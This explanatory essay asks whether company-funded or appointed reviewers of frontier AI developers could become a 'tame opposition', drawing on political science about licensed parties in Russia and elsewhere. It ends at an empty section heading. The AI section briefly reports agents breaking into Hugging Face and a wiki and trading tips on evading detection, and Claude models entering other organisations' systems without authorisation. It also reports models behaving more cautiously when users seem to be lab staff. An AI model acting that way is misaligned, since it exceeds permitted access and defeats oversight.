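# Tame opposition in AI governance: whether appointed or company-funded critics can check frontier AI developers

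## Who reviews frontier AI companies from outside

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They test their own models, and many also bring in outside reviewers to run tests, check the company's safety work or give advice. Some reviewers work for governments, others for security firms or nonprofits. Nearly all depend on the developer for something, even if it is only permission to use a model before its release.

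On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, promised outside evaluators a standing place inside his company, with access like an employee's, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has merged with the developer xAI, responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). By the end of the month six companies had signed an accord at the White House that calls for outside auditors.

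Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks soon find themselves criticising friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Critics whom a company admits, houses or pays may be critics in name only. Yet Chiodo also holds that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. A reviewer who sits among the staff is well placed to learn where the problems are, but also gains reasons to go easy on the people there.

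Political scientists describe a similar problem in authoritarian politics. Some governments keep a tame opposition, a party that criticises the government in public but depends on it and avoids any challenge that would constrain it. Whether the reviewers of AI companies are a tame opposition, or will become one, is an open question. It helps to know first who they are and why people want them.

### Why outside review is wanted

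Developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own models, including internal test results, transcripts of attempts to break a model and incident reports. The public sees only what they choose to release. Anthropic's model cards (the documents it publishes with a new model) and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in his essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treated the line as an admission that even a long report may be incomplete.

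Developers also gain from favourable conclusions. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A reviewer's conclusion that a model is unsafe or that a developer's practices fall short could therefore cost the developer a lot of money, particularly if it delayed a release.

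Events in 2026 gave people reason to worry about what AI companies don't disclose. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that researchers later found an earlier incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about. In that incident, agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to trade tips on evading detection. On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

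Developers publish bad news about themselves, but outside readers cannot tell how much they held back. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases reported by Anthropic in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic risks.

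There may also be a technical reason to test models under many user identities, whether the testers work inside or outside the company. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when users seemed to work at AI labs. A developer's own staff may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. That would be a reason for outside testing, although a famous outside evaluator might see the same better behaviour.

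### What reviewers do

An evaluation measures what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it set tasks. For example, the nonprofit METR estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is roughly how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Such work requires unusual access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. Those who worked on cybersecurity and biology tried the model with and without its safeguards, and several groups could read its written reasoning, which might show signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

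Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. For example, a red-teamer might spend a day rewording a request for instructions to grow a pathogen until a chatbot that normally refuses provides them. OpenAI distinguishes this from a milder exercise in which it gave biology experts a version of a model that refuses nothing. The experts worked through their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert.

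An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a standard, as accountants do with a company's books. AI has nothing quite like this yet, because there is no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. OpenAI arranged something similar for gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify. It had tried to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do by retraining the models. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated the experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its methods and results instead. Over several weeks, the reviewers recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and gave its reasons for rejecting others. The review was useful, and by OpenAI's account it changed the final procedure.

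An advisory body gives opinions and does not have to test anything. For example, OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI advises the company on how its products affect users' mental health.

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's September promise is the leading example. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Anthropic's evaluators work alongside staff in a similar way, but they are there at Anthropic's invitation and lack the authority of bank supervisors, who work for a state that can fine a bank or restrict its business.

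### Five kinds of reviewer

Any of this work can come from several sorts of organisation. Sorting them by who creates them and who pays gives five kinds.

| Kind | Who creates it | Who pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | A national government | Taxpayers | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Intergovernmental scientific panel | Many governments together | Mostly governments | The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
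| Board created by a developer | The developer | The developer | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI |
| Contracted firm | Private founders | The developer, as a client | Irregular, a security company that assessed GPT-5 |
| Nonprofit funded by donations | Private founders | Donors | METR; Transluce |

Government institutes mostly get access to unreleased models through agreements with the developers. In May 2026 the US government announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate their new models before release, under Biden-era deals that officials had renegotiated (CGTN, 2026). Intergovernmental panels are further removed from the companies. The United Nations panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, assesses existing research and reports on it to governments but does not inspect companies.

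The kinds of outside reviewer overlap, especially in their funding. OpenAI offers compensation to every outside assessor it works with, in cash or free use of its models, and some decline on principle. A nonprofit that lives on donations can therefore still take a developer's money for a particular job. One that refuses the money still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and signs a confidentiality agreement to get it. OpenAI states that payment never depends on the result of an assessment. It also reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy.

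### What company leaders pledged in September 2026

In June, Amodei had asked for tougher measures than he did in his September essay. The Decoder reported that he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the US aviation authority can ground an unsafe aircraft.

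The September plan has three steps, and Anthropic took on the first immediately and on its own. Embedded evaluators, such as METR, Amodei's example, are to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. According to Nolan, they get the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic keeps a contractual right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information before publication, but Amodei wrote that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this distinction will hold under commercial pressure.

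In the other two steps, Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where such coordination raises legal problems, and he wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match what Anthropic had done. His June proposal included the power to stop a release. The embedded evaluators lack that power, and their influence comes from what they can publish.

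Rivals did offer support, but in loose terms. Ough (2026) notes in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that these chief executives rarely back one another in public; Musk is a bitter critic of Altman, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman agreed that development needed to slow down. Later that month he said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Statements like these let a company decide for itself when it has met their terms.

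Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive now wanted to slow, and asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, did not want a regulator under White House control, so he argued for independent bodies to set standards and carry out audits.

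Embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei moved back towards legislation, proposing that it include both embedded evaluators and requirements for testing and auditing.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", his preferred name for it. The same day, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

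The document is very short. By Mascellino's account it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
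- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Under the accord, the auditor judges the company's own controls, and the accord names only the company's own directors as readers of the auditor's reports. Zuckerberg described much the same scheme to reporters, with internal risk reviews followed by outside auditors and evaluators, and then directors who independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that this leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

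The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although some laws separately impose audit duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A government, too, can have reasons to go easy on a developer. The same report notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, and that Brockman and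 his wife gave it $25 million.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the six companies agreed to deadlines in December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, they are to hire an external auditor, form the internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee by then. These commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts in December may begin a month or more before there are standards for the controls it has to judge, and the company being audited will write those standards.

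A reviewer is a check on a developer if it can find serious faults, is willing to report them, and can impose consequences if the developer ignores them. The September pledges mainly concern finding and reporting. Can reviewers restrain a developer if they owe their access, appointment or income to that developer or to a government friendly to it? If a reviewer reports no faults, how could an outsider who sees only public information tell whether the reviewer looked hard and found nothing, did not look, or found something and kept quiet?

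## What tame opposition is and how governments produce it

In 1989 Nigeria's military ruler, General Ibrahim Babangida, promised a return to democracy and founded both parties that were to take part. One was to stand "a little to the left" and the other "a little to the right". According to *Managing Opposition in a Hybrid Regime* (March 2009), the government funded both and gave them identical headquarters and nearly identical programmes. Nigerians nicknamed them the Yes Party and the Yes, Sir Party.

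A body is a tame opposition only if it presents itself as a critic, depends on those in power and avoids constraining them. A party that openly backs the government is an ally. A party that goes easy on the government without depending on it may agree with it or lack courage. Some bodies, such as state-funded courts that rule against ministers, depend on a government but still constrain it.

Tame parties can be outspoken. A Just Russia, which officials in the Russian president's administration helped to create in 2006, called local bureaucrats criminal swindlers and complained about restrictive election laws. But March found that it rarely aimed such attacks at the federal government and never at the president.

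Political scientists have several names for tame opposition. Juan Linz, writing in 1973 about Franco's Spain, described a semi-opposition of groups that stood outside the ruling circle and criticised it, but were willing to share power without challenging the regime. Some had serious aims, such as the monarchists, who wanted a king. A pseudo-opposition has no such aims and only pretends to oppose the regime.

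Giovanni Sartori's *Parties and Party Systems* (1976) focuses on rules more than motives. In his "hegemonic party system", one party always governs and the others exist by its permission, as licensed satellites. They can hold seats and complain, but they cannot compete for power on equal terms. His main examples were Mexico and communist Poland. March uses the term "parastatal opposition" for parties that the state partly or completely controls and that imitate opposition to steer it in directions that help the regime.

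These categories overlap but are not identical. The monarchists under Franco were a semi-opposition but hardly a parastatal one, because he did not create them. A licensed party might also resent its licence and try to escape it. Whether a party is tame depends on its behaviour as well as its origin.

### Loyal, repressed, fronted and captured

The term "loyal opposition" causes a lot of confusion because it has two nearly opposite meanings. In one, the opposition accepts the constitution and its rules but really tries to replace or constrain the government, as Britain's Labour Party did for 14 years before it won the 2024 election. The British state has paid the leader of the opposition a salary since 1937, and it gives opposition parties money for their parliamentary work. This doesn't tame them, because the payments follow fixed rules. A prime minister who wanted to punish an awkward opponent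 would have to change those rules in public. Writers on authoritarian countries often use the term in the other sense. *Political oppositions beyond liberal democracy* gives it as one name for the parties that a regime admits to official politics.

A repressed opposition threatens the rulers, who punish it. The Russian authorities kept Alexei Navalny, an anti-corruption campaigner, out of the 2018 presidential election and imprisoned him in 2021. He died in an Arctic penal colony in 2024. Governments also punish tame parties that go too far, so an arrest doesn't always mean that an opposition threatens the rulers.

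A tame opposition claims to be against its patron, though their connection may be public. Putin, for example, admitted that he had helped to create the party A Just Russia. A front group, by contrast, hides its sponsor and argues the sponsor's case. In 1993 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance with money from the tobacco company Philip Morris, and presented it as a movement of ordinary smokers who opposed smoking bans.

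Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. A well-known case is the US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Government investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. The agency had legal power it could have used over those companies. Most tame parties, by contrast, never had much power and have depended from the start on the people they are supposed to criticise.

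### How governments make one

The most direct method is for the government to found an opposition party itself. Chun Doo-hwan, who ruled South Korea from 1980, banned the existing opposition parties and created new ones to draw in their activists. Voters may recognise such a party as the government's creation, as Nigerians did. The government may also lose control of the party. Babangida's left-leaning party won Nigeria's 1993 presidential election, and the army refused to recognise the result.

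A government can produce tame opposition without founding a party if it decides which parties may exist. March notes that strict registration rules are popular with such governments because they are formally legal and predictable. In 1996 another Nigerian ruler, General Sani Abacha, let five parties register, and all five endorsed him as the only candidate for president. Registration can also give officials wide discretion. In 2007 Russian officials turned down a nationalist party called Great Russia, although its founders had copied their statutes exactly from those of A Just Russia, which the same officials had registered.

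Once a party is legal, the rulers can reward it for cooperating. Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes this bargain in Russia, where three parties besides the ruling United Russia had long held seats in parliament: the Communists, the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party and A Just Russia. The Kremlin could ask them to support important laws, tone down their rhetoric, avoid sensitive subjects and withdraw candidates it disliked. In return, they got a more or less guaranteed share of the vote and could put their financial backers on their candidate lists. In the years before 2019, each also received a regional governorship.

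Political scientists call this co-optation, which means winning a potential opponent's cooperation with posts, money, access or policy concessions. A post is often worth more than its salary, because a deputy can lobby for his own businesses, get permits faster and enjoy some immunity from prosecution. *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes* tested whether such inducements work, using 150,000 votes by individual members of Kuwait's National Assembly. Both money and policy concessions won cooperation with the government's programme. But a deputy who trades his vote for a policy his constituents want has represented them at least to some extent, unlike one who trades it for a contract.

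Corrupt rewards can also be used later to threaten the deputies who took them. *Corruption and Cooptation in Autocracy*, which draws on Russian cases, argues that deputies who enrich themselves create compromising material that the regime can use if they defy it. Voting with the government then gives an opposition deputy some protection.

The rulers may also choose which members of a party benefit. Riddle, a site that analyses Russian politics, reports that the authorities now give reserved seats more often to long-serving committee chairmen they find predictable than to strong regional politicians. It mentions a cosmonaut, Novitsky, who was due to stand for the Communists in the Irkutsk region, although he had no previous connection with the party and the region already had popular Communist politicians.

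### Admitting some opponents and excluding others

Many authoritarian governments now let a "systemic" opposition into elections and parliament and keep a "non-systemic" one out, while few admit or ban every opponent. Dividing the opposition this way weakens the excluded groups and also changes what the admitted ones want.

Ellen Lust-Okar explained how governments produce tame opposition in *Structuring Conflict in the Arab World* (2005). She compared the monarchies of Jordan and Morocco with republican Egypt and asked why opposition parties kept protesting through long economic crises in some places and gave up in others. She found that the difference depended less on whether the ruler was a king or a president than on whether he treated his opponents alike. In the 1990s Jordan's king let both Islamist and secular opponents take part in politics. The rulers of Morocco and Egypt let some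 groups take part and excluded others, mainly Islamists.

Suppose a legal party in Morocco is thinking of calling a strike over food prices. It has permission to organise, so it can start a protest at fairly low risk. An excluded group would take a huge risk by starting a protest alone, but a much smaller risk by joining someone else's. Once there, its members might demand the end of the monarchy, when the legal party only wanted lower food prices. The government would hold the legal party responsible, and the party could lose its privileges.

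So the stronger the excluded group becomes, the less willing the legal party is to start protests. By Lust-Okar's account, Morocco's legal opposition mobilised people early in the crisis but grew reluctant as the Islamists gained support, although the economic grievances remained. In Jordan the parties had less reason to fear one another, and they kept protesting. A ruler in Morocco's position doesn't have to threaten or bribe the legal party each time, because the party has its own reasons to hold back.

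Later research on Morocco fits this logic. *Political oppositions beyond liberal democracy* cites work that found left-wing and Islamist movements cooperated more readily when both were outside official politics and had no electoral interests to protect.

Parties that a government allows to compete can also weaken a boycott. In Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party governed for some seventy years, the main independent opposition party was inclined to boycott elections it thought unfair. Small satellite parties ran anyway, so the ruling party still had opponents. March repeats a description of them as "electoral scabs". Their leaders got seats in Congress and made money from their parties' registrations.

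### Punishing those who go too far

A licence or a post keeps a party obedient only if the party might lose it. Rulers usually have milder options than prison, such as striking a candidate off the ballot, encouraging a party to split, or demanding a new leader.

Russia's Communists have recently met the harsher kind of treatment. Meduza's *Gerrymandering à la russe* (2026) describes pressure on the party before the parliamentary election of September 2026, including a series of criminal cases in the Siberian region of Altai Krai. The security services detained a Communist member of the regional assembly and her aide in November 2025, two more lawmakers in February, another deputy's aide in April, and the regional party committee's secretary and its former chief accountant in May. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that investigators accused the assembly member detained in November and her aide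 of embezzling just over 3 million roubles (about $39,000). It wrote that such troubles had "coincidentally" followed a period of Communist success.

Some of the accused may be guilty. A government that tolerates petty corruption among opposition politicians can later prosecute the ones it dislikes on true charges, and the rest will learn not to displease it. The party was already drifting from its assigned role by then. Bondarenko dates its decline as a reliable Kremlin partner to the unpopular pension reform of 2018.

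### The making of A Just Russia

The Kremlin wanted a friendly left-wing party for more than a decade before it got one that lasted. In 1995 Ivan Rybkin, the speaker of the Duma (the lower house of parliament), led an early attempt. It won 1.1 per cent of the vote, and *Rybkinizatsiia* became a Russian word for betrayal followed by oblivion. Motherland, a bloc the Kremlin set up in 2003, did much better and helped to halve the Communist vote. But it began to act like a real party, with ambitions well beyond the one or two per cent its sponsors had in mind.

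On 24 March 2006 Vladislav Surkov, the president's deputy chief of staff, explained the next attempt to a meeting of the Russian Party of Life. He complained that Russian society had no "'second leg' on which to step when the first has gone numb". The first leg was United Russia, and Surkov wanted a force that could at some point replace it. He also told the party that it was better for voters hostile to the authorities to come to them than to go to "destructive forces". March notes that the Party of Life was known, if at all, for vague populism and for protecting the Russian muskrat. Its leader, Sergei Mironov, had run against Putin for president in 2004 while supporting him, and had come last.

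Surkov had in mind the perhaps 30 per cent of Russians who were moderately left-wing, liked Putin and disliked his government's economic policies. United Russia, which supported a flat income tax, had little to offer them. From 2007 all seats in the Duma would go to parties in proportion to their national vote, so United Russia would need about 66 per cent to keep the roughly 300 seats it held. A second party loyal to Putin could collect votes that United Russia would not win.

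The merger was supposed to join the Party of Life with Motherland and the Russian Pensioners' Party. Motherland and the Pensioners' Party had shown some independence, so in March 2006 the authorities removed them from the ballot in most of the regional elections. Both parties soon had new leaders, who met Putin and agreed to merge. A Just Russia was founded on 28 October 2006 with Mironov as its leader. Surkov allowed it to criticise United Russia but not to "spar with" it.

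It attracted money and members quickly. By March 2007 its campaign funds had reached $17 million, compared with United Russia's $25 million. In that month's regional elections it won 15.5 per cent of the party-list vote, and it came first in Stavropol, where United Russia's governor was deeply unpopular, with nearly 38 per cent. Mayors who had quarrelled with governors joined, as did politicians who were too far down United Russia's list to win a seat.

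A Just Russia did better than its sponsors wanted. To take votes from the Communists, it had to sound more oppositional than the Communists did. But the Communists had already lost all but their most committed supporters, so any further gains by A Just Russia were likely to come at United Russia's expense. The party's growth also risked setting one group of officials against another. Putin was due to leave the presidency in 2008, and the Kremlin feared an open fight within the elite over who would succeed him.

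So the two parties agreed a truce. A Just Russia left some of its more interesting politicians off its list for the Duma election, allegedly under Kremlin pressure. Then Putin announced that he would head United Russia's list himself. A Just Russia had presented itself as supporting Putin against the bad officials around him, and now he was leading those officials' party. Members and donors left. A Just Russia narrowly entered the Duma that December with 7.7 per cent of the vote and 38 seats, and days later it joined three other parties in proposing Dmitry Medvedev, Putin's choice, as the next president.

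The party later alternated between supporting the government and opposing it. *Reducing Protest Through Elite Co-optation* (Dollbaum 2016) reports that in 2009 the party voted for tighter restrictions on street protest and later withdrew its support. In 2011, after Mironov lost his post as chairman of the upper house, it declared "absolute opposition" to Putin's government and began to allow criticism of the national leadership. Some of its deputies joined the mass protests after that year's Duma election. In 2013 it expelled two of the best known, Gennady Gudkov and his son Dmitry, for helping to organise protests against the regime. It merged in 2021 with a party led by the nationalist writer Zakhar Prilepin, and its leaders backed the invasion of Ukraine the following year.

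March thinks the most sceptical analysts went too far in calling the party a fake. It had real members, some convinced socialists among its deputies, and voters who found the Communists too radical and United Russia too bureaucratic. He thought it conceivable that a party like it could win 15 to 20 per cent in a freer election. But it failed as a "second leg". Frolov argued in *Leading the Opposition With the People's Front* that this was because Putin's elite preferred to join the stronger party. An ambitious official had little to gain from the second party when everyone knew which one the president favoured.

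In communist East Germany, several non-communist "bloc parties", including the Liberal Democrats and the Christian Democrats, had guaranteed seats in parliament and governed alongside the ruling Socialist Unity Party. Voters got a single joint list of candidates. The bloc parties voted for nearly everything the government proposed. A rare exception came in 1972, when some Christian Democrats refused to support legalising abortion. The bloc parties' job was to reach and monitor groups that the communists found hard to absorb, such as churchgoers and farmers. One of them, the National Democratic Party, was meant for former Nazis and soldiers.

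March counts these parties as precedents for A Just Russia because the state controlled them. But they did not pretend to oppose the government, so they were more like junior partners than a tame opposition. A Just Russia was designed for people who wanted to vote against the regime, while an East German voter could hardly have mistaken these parties for a way to do that.

### What rulers gain

Governments create tame opposition partly to make politics look competitive. In March 2007 Surkov cited A Just Russia's regional results as evidence that the "ferocity" of political battle in Russia was not waning. This claim was useful at home and also abroad, where Western governments complained about unfair elections. It was partly true, since the parties did compete for local offices, in some places viciously, but only as far as the Kremlin allowed.

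A tame party also gives discontented politicians, as well as voters, a harmless outlet. An official whom United Russia has passed over can join a permitted opposition party without becoming a traitor, which makes him less likely to help opponents outside the system. March lists co-opting such people among the main advantages the Kremlin saw in A Just Russia.

Rulers who control elections and the press have trouble finding out what people think, and a permitted opposition can help. The Kremlin learned from the Stavropol result how badly its governor was doing, and he resigned the following year. But taming critics may also reduce what a ruler learns from them, since critics with a lot to lose tend to say less. Dollbaum cites a study of Vietnam's parliament by Malesky and Schuler, who found that deputies were less active and less critical if they had more to lose, such as financial aid for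 their province.

Finally, tame opposition divides a ruler's opponents, for the reasons Lust-Okar gave. In Russia, the permitted opposition parties were also divided among themselves. A Just Russia devoted much of its effort to attacking the Communists, whom it called an obsolete "pseudo-opposition".

These advantages come with a problem that March thinks has no stable solution. If the rulers control an opposition party too tightly, voters stop believing in it and it stops being useful. If they give it more freedom, it might become a real competitor. Planning does not help much, because the right amount of freedom depends on how popular the party becomes, which nobody knows in advance.

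It is hard to say how much any of this prolongs a regime's life. Several large comparisons of countries have found that authoritarian regimes with parties and a legislature last longer than those without. But Pepinsky, a political scientist whose criticism Dollbaum discusses, points out that the conditions that lead a ruler to set up these institutions may also keep him in power. For example, a dictator who is already secure can allow a parliament at little risk to himself. Comparing regions within one country reduces this problem, since they share a president, a constitution and a ruling party.

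### Evidence from Russia's regions

Reuter and Robertson (2015), in *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, studied Russia's 83 regional legislatures to find out whether opposition leaders who receive something valuable from the regime keep their supporters quiet in return.

Reuter and Robertson measured what the leaders received by counting the senior posts that opposition politicians held in each legislature: speaker, deputy speaker and committee chair. These posts bring staff, influence over the agenda and better opportunities to make money. More importantly, a simple majority can give them out and take them back at any time, and United Russia usually had that majority. An ordinary seat is safer, because the deputy keeps it until the next election. To measure protest, they counted the demonstrations, strikes and similar events that the Communist Party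 officially held in each region every month between 2007 and 2012.

The Communists organised fewer protests where they had more of these posts. Reuter and Robertson concluded that legislatures can reduce protest by giving opposition leaders a share of the spoils, as well as by giving their voters a say.

The finding is consistent with posts taming people, but other explanations are possible. The posts weren't assigned at random, and United Russia may have given them to Communists who were already cooperative, in which case the posts would be more a sign of tameness than a cause of it. This worry is more serious because Dollbaum found only a moderate correlation between the Communists' share of seats and their number of senior posts (0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match), so something besides the party's size affected who got them. The count of party events also leaves out members who joined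 protests organised by others, and many of the protests were about local matters, which rarely bring down a government.

Dollbaum tried to deal with the last two problems. He studied the three months after the Duma election of 4 December 2011, when evidence of fraud brought huge crowds onto the streets in many cities. The protests were about the regime itself, and any opposition party could gain by joining them. He covered 76 regions, leaving out Moscow and regions where United Russia had no majority in the legislature. He counted the events each party organised, and used photographs and videos of all the protests to estimate how many people were carrying a party's flags or wearing its scarves.

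He then estimated how much protest changed with each additional senior post, controlling for population, local press freedom, the party's vote share and several other factors.

| Party | Protests it organised (of 481) | Change in its protests per extra post | Change in its visible activists per extra post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communists | 110 | 4% fewer (could be chance) | 12% more (could be chance) |
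| Liberal Democrats | 45 | 50% fewer (narrowly misses the loosest usual test) | 78% fewer |
| A Just Russia | 12 | 61% fewer (passes only the loosest usual test) | 62% fewer |

For the Liberal Democrats and A Just Russia, posts were associated with much less protest, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. A Just Russia organised only a dozen protests nationwide, and its branches were mostly inactive whether or not they had posts. The simple correlation between its posts and its protests was almost zero, and the effect appeared only after Dollbaum adjusted for the other factors. He also acknowledged that counting scarves in photographs is a rough method.

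The Communist result is surprising because Reuter and Robertson had studied the same party. Dollbaum suggested that a committee chair in a regional assembly may be enough to discourage a protest about local matters, but not one about a stolen national election. In a conference abstract based on the same research, Dollbaum instead reported that posts affected how many events the Communists organised but had little bearing on what ordinary members did. The two versions differ on whether posts influenced the party's leaders, but in both, posts did not stop ordinary members from protesting.

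That may have to do with how the parties are organised. The Liberal Democrats have a strict hierarchy that gives local branches little freedom, while Communist branches are more independent. A regime that wins over the leader of a centralised party might get the members as well, whereas in a looser party it may get only the leader.

The Communists' national leader, Gennady Zyuganov, condemned the 2011 election on television, then fell silent when his party received several leadership posts in the new Duma. He seems to have stopped objecting in exchange for the posts, but he may also have wanted to avoid the new election the protesters were asking for. His party had just done very well at the polls and might have lost seats in another vote.

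## How tame and genuine opposition parties are told apart

Outsiders rarely see a bargain like the one Zyuganov may have struck after the 2011 election, so they have to judge a party by its history, its money, its votes and what happens to it when it does well. Research on licensed parties suggests eight questions, though every warning sign could have an innocent explanation.

| Question | What suggests a tame party | What else could explain it |
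|---|---|---|
| Who founded it? | The rulers or their officials | The founders may since have lost control |
| Who can deregister it? | Officials, at their own discretion | Every legal party in the country faces the same officials |
| Who picks its leaders? | The rulers, openly or through pressure | Members may have chosen someone cautious |
| Who funds it? | The rulers, or donors who need their favour | Public money that follows fixed rules |
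| Which subjects does it avoid? | The ruler himself, his family, his wars | Fear of prison |
| How does it vote on what the ruler cares about most? | With him | It may agree with him, or have won changes beforehand |
| Does it try to win? | It runs weak candidates or none | It may be short of money |
| How does the ruler react when it wins? | He accepts the result | The post may not matter to him |

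The questions about founding, registration, leaders and money concern a party's dependence, and the others concern its conduct. A tame party should do badly on both sets of questions.

Turovsky (2015), in *Systemic Opposition at Russia's Gubernatorial Elections*, objects to dividing the Russian opposition into "real" and "pretending" parties. He argues that no opposition party has had a chance of national power since Zyuganov lost the 1996 presidential election, so it made sense for them to pursue regional posts and seats. Such a party still has its own organisation, views and angry voters. This is a fair objection to guessing at politicians' sincerity, but it matters less for judging their conduct, because a party that never constrains the government has much the same effect whether its leaders are cynics or realists.

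### How experts rate opposition parties

V-Dem (short for Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts about dependence directly: "Are opposition parties independent and autonomous of the ruling regime?" It defines an opposition party as any party outside the government, with no control over the executive. The experts choose one of five answers for each year:

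- 0: The country does not allow opposition parties.
- 1: No opposition party is autonomous. The regime has selected or co-opted them all.
- 2: At least some opposition parties are autonomous.
- 3: Most significant opposition parties are autonomous.
- 4: All opposition parties are autonomous.

V-Dem tries to limit the effect of personal opinion on its ratings (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). It aims for five experts per country on every question, at least three of them nationals or permanent residents. Most of the experts are academics, and V-Dem turns away people with close ties to parties or senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly because some would be in danger at home and partly because governments have reasons to try to influence the ratings.

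Two experts who agree on the facts may still give different answers, because one may choose "some" where the other chooses "most". V-Dem therefore encourages its experts to rate a second country and to score short descriptions of imaginary countries, so that it can compare how different experts rate the same case. Experts also state how confident they are in each rating, on a scale from 1 to 100. A statistical model then estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is and combines the answers into a score on a continuous scale. The margin of uncertainty is wider when the experts disagree more or when there are fewer of them.

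Each rating covers a whole country, so a rating of 2 means that at least one opposition party is autonomous but doesn't identify which one. The ratings also track political freedom in general very closely. V-Dem uses them as one of six components in an index of freedom of association, and according to V-Dem's *Structure of Aggregation*, only about 2 per cent of their variation is separate from what all six have in common.

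They are still useful for seeing how common partial control is. Buckles's doctoral dissertation, *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* (2017), used them to compare dictatorships since the Second World War. It found that since the early 1990s, only a small fraction of dictatorships have controlled the whole opposition, and every opposition party was autonomous in only about a fifth. Most had both controlled and autonomous parties, so somebody still has to tell them apart one by one.

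### Poland's satellites change sides

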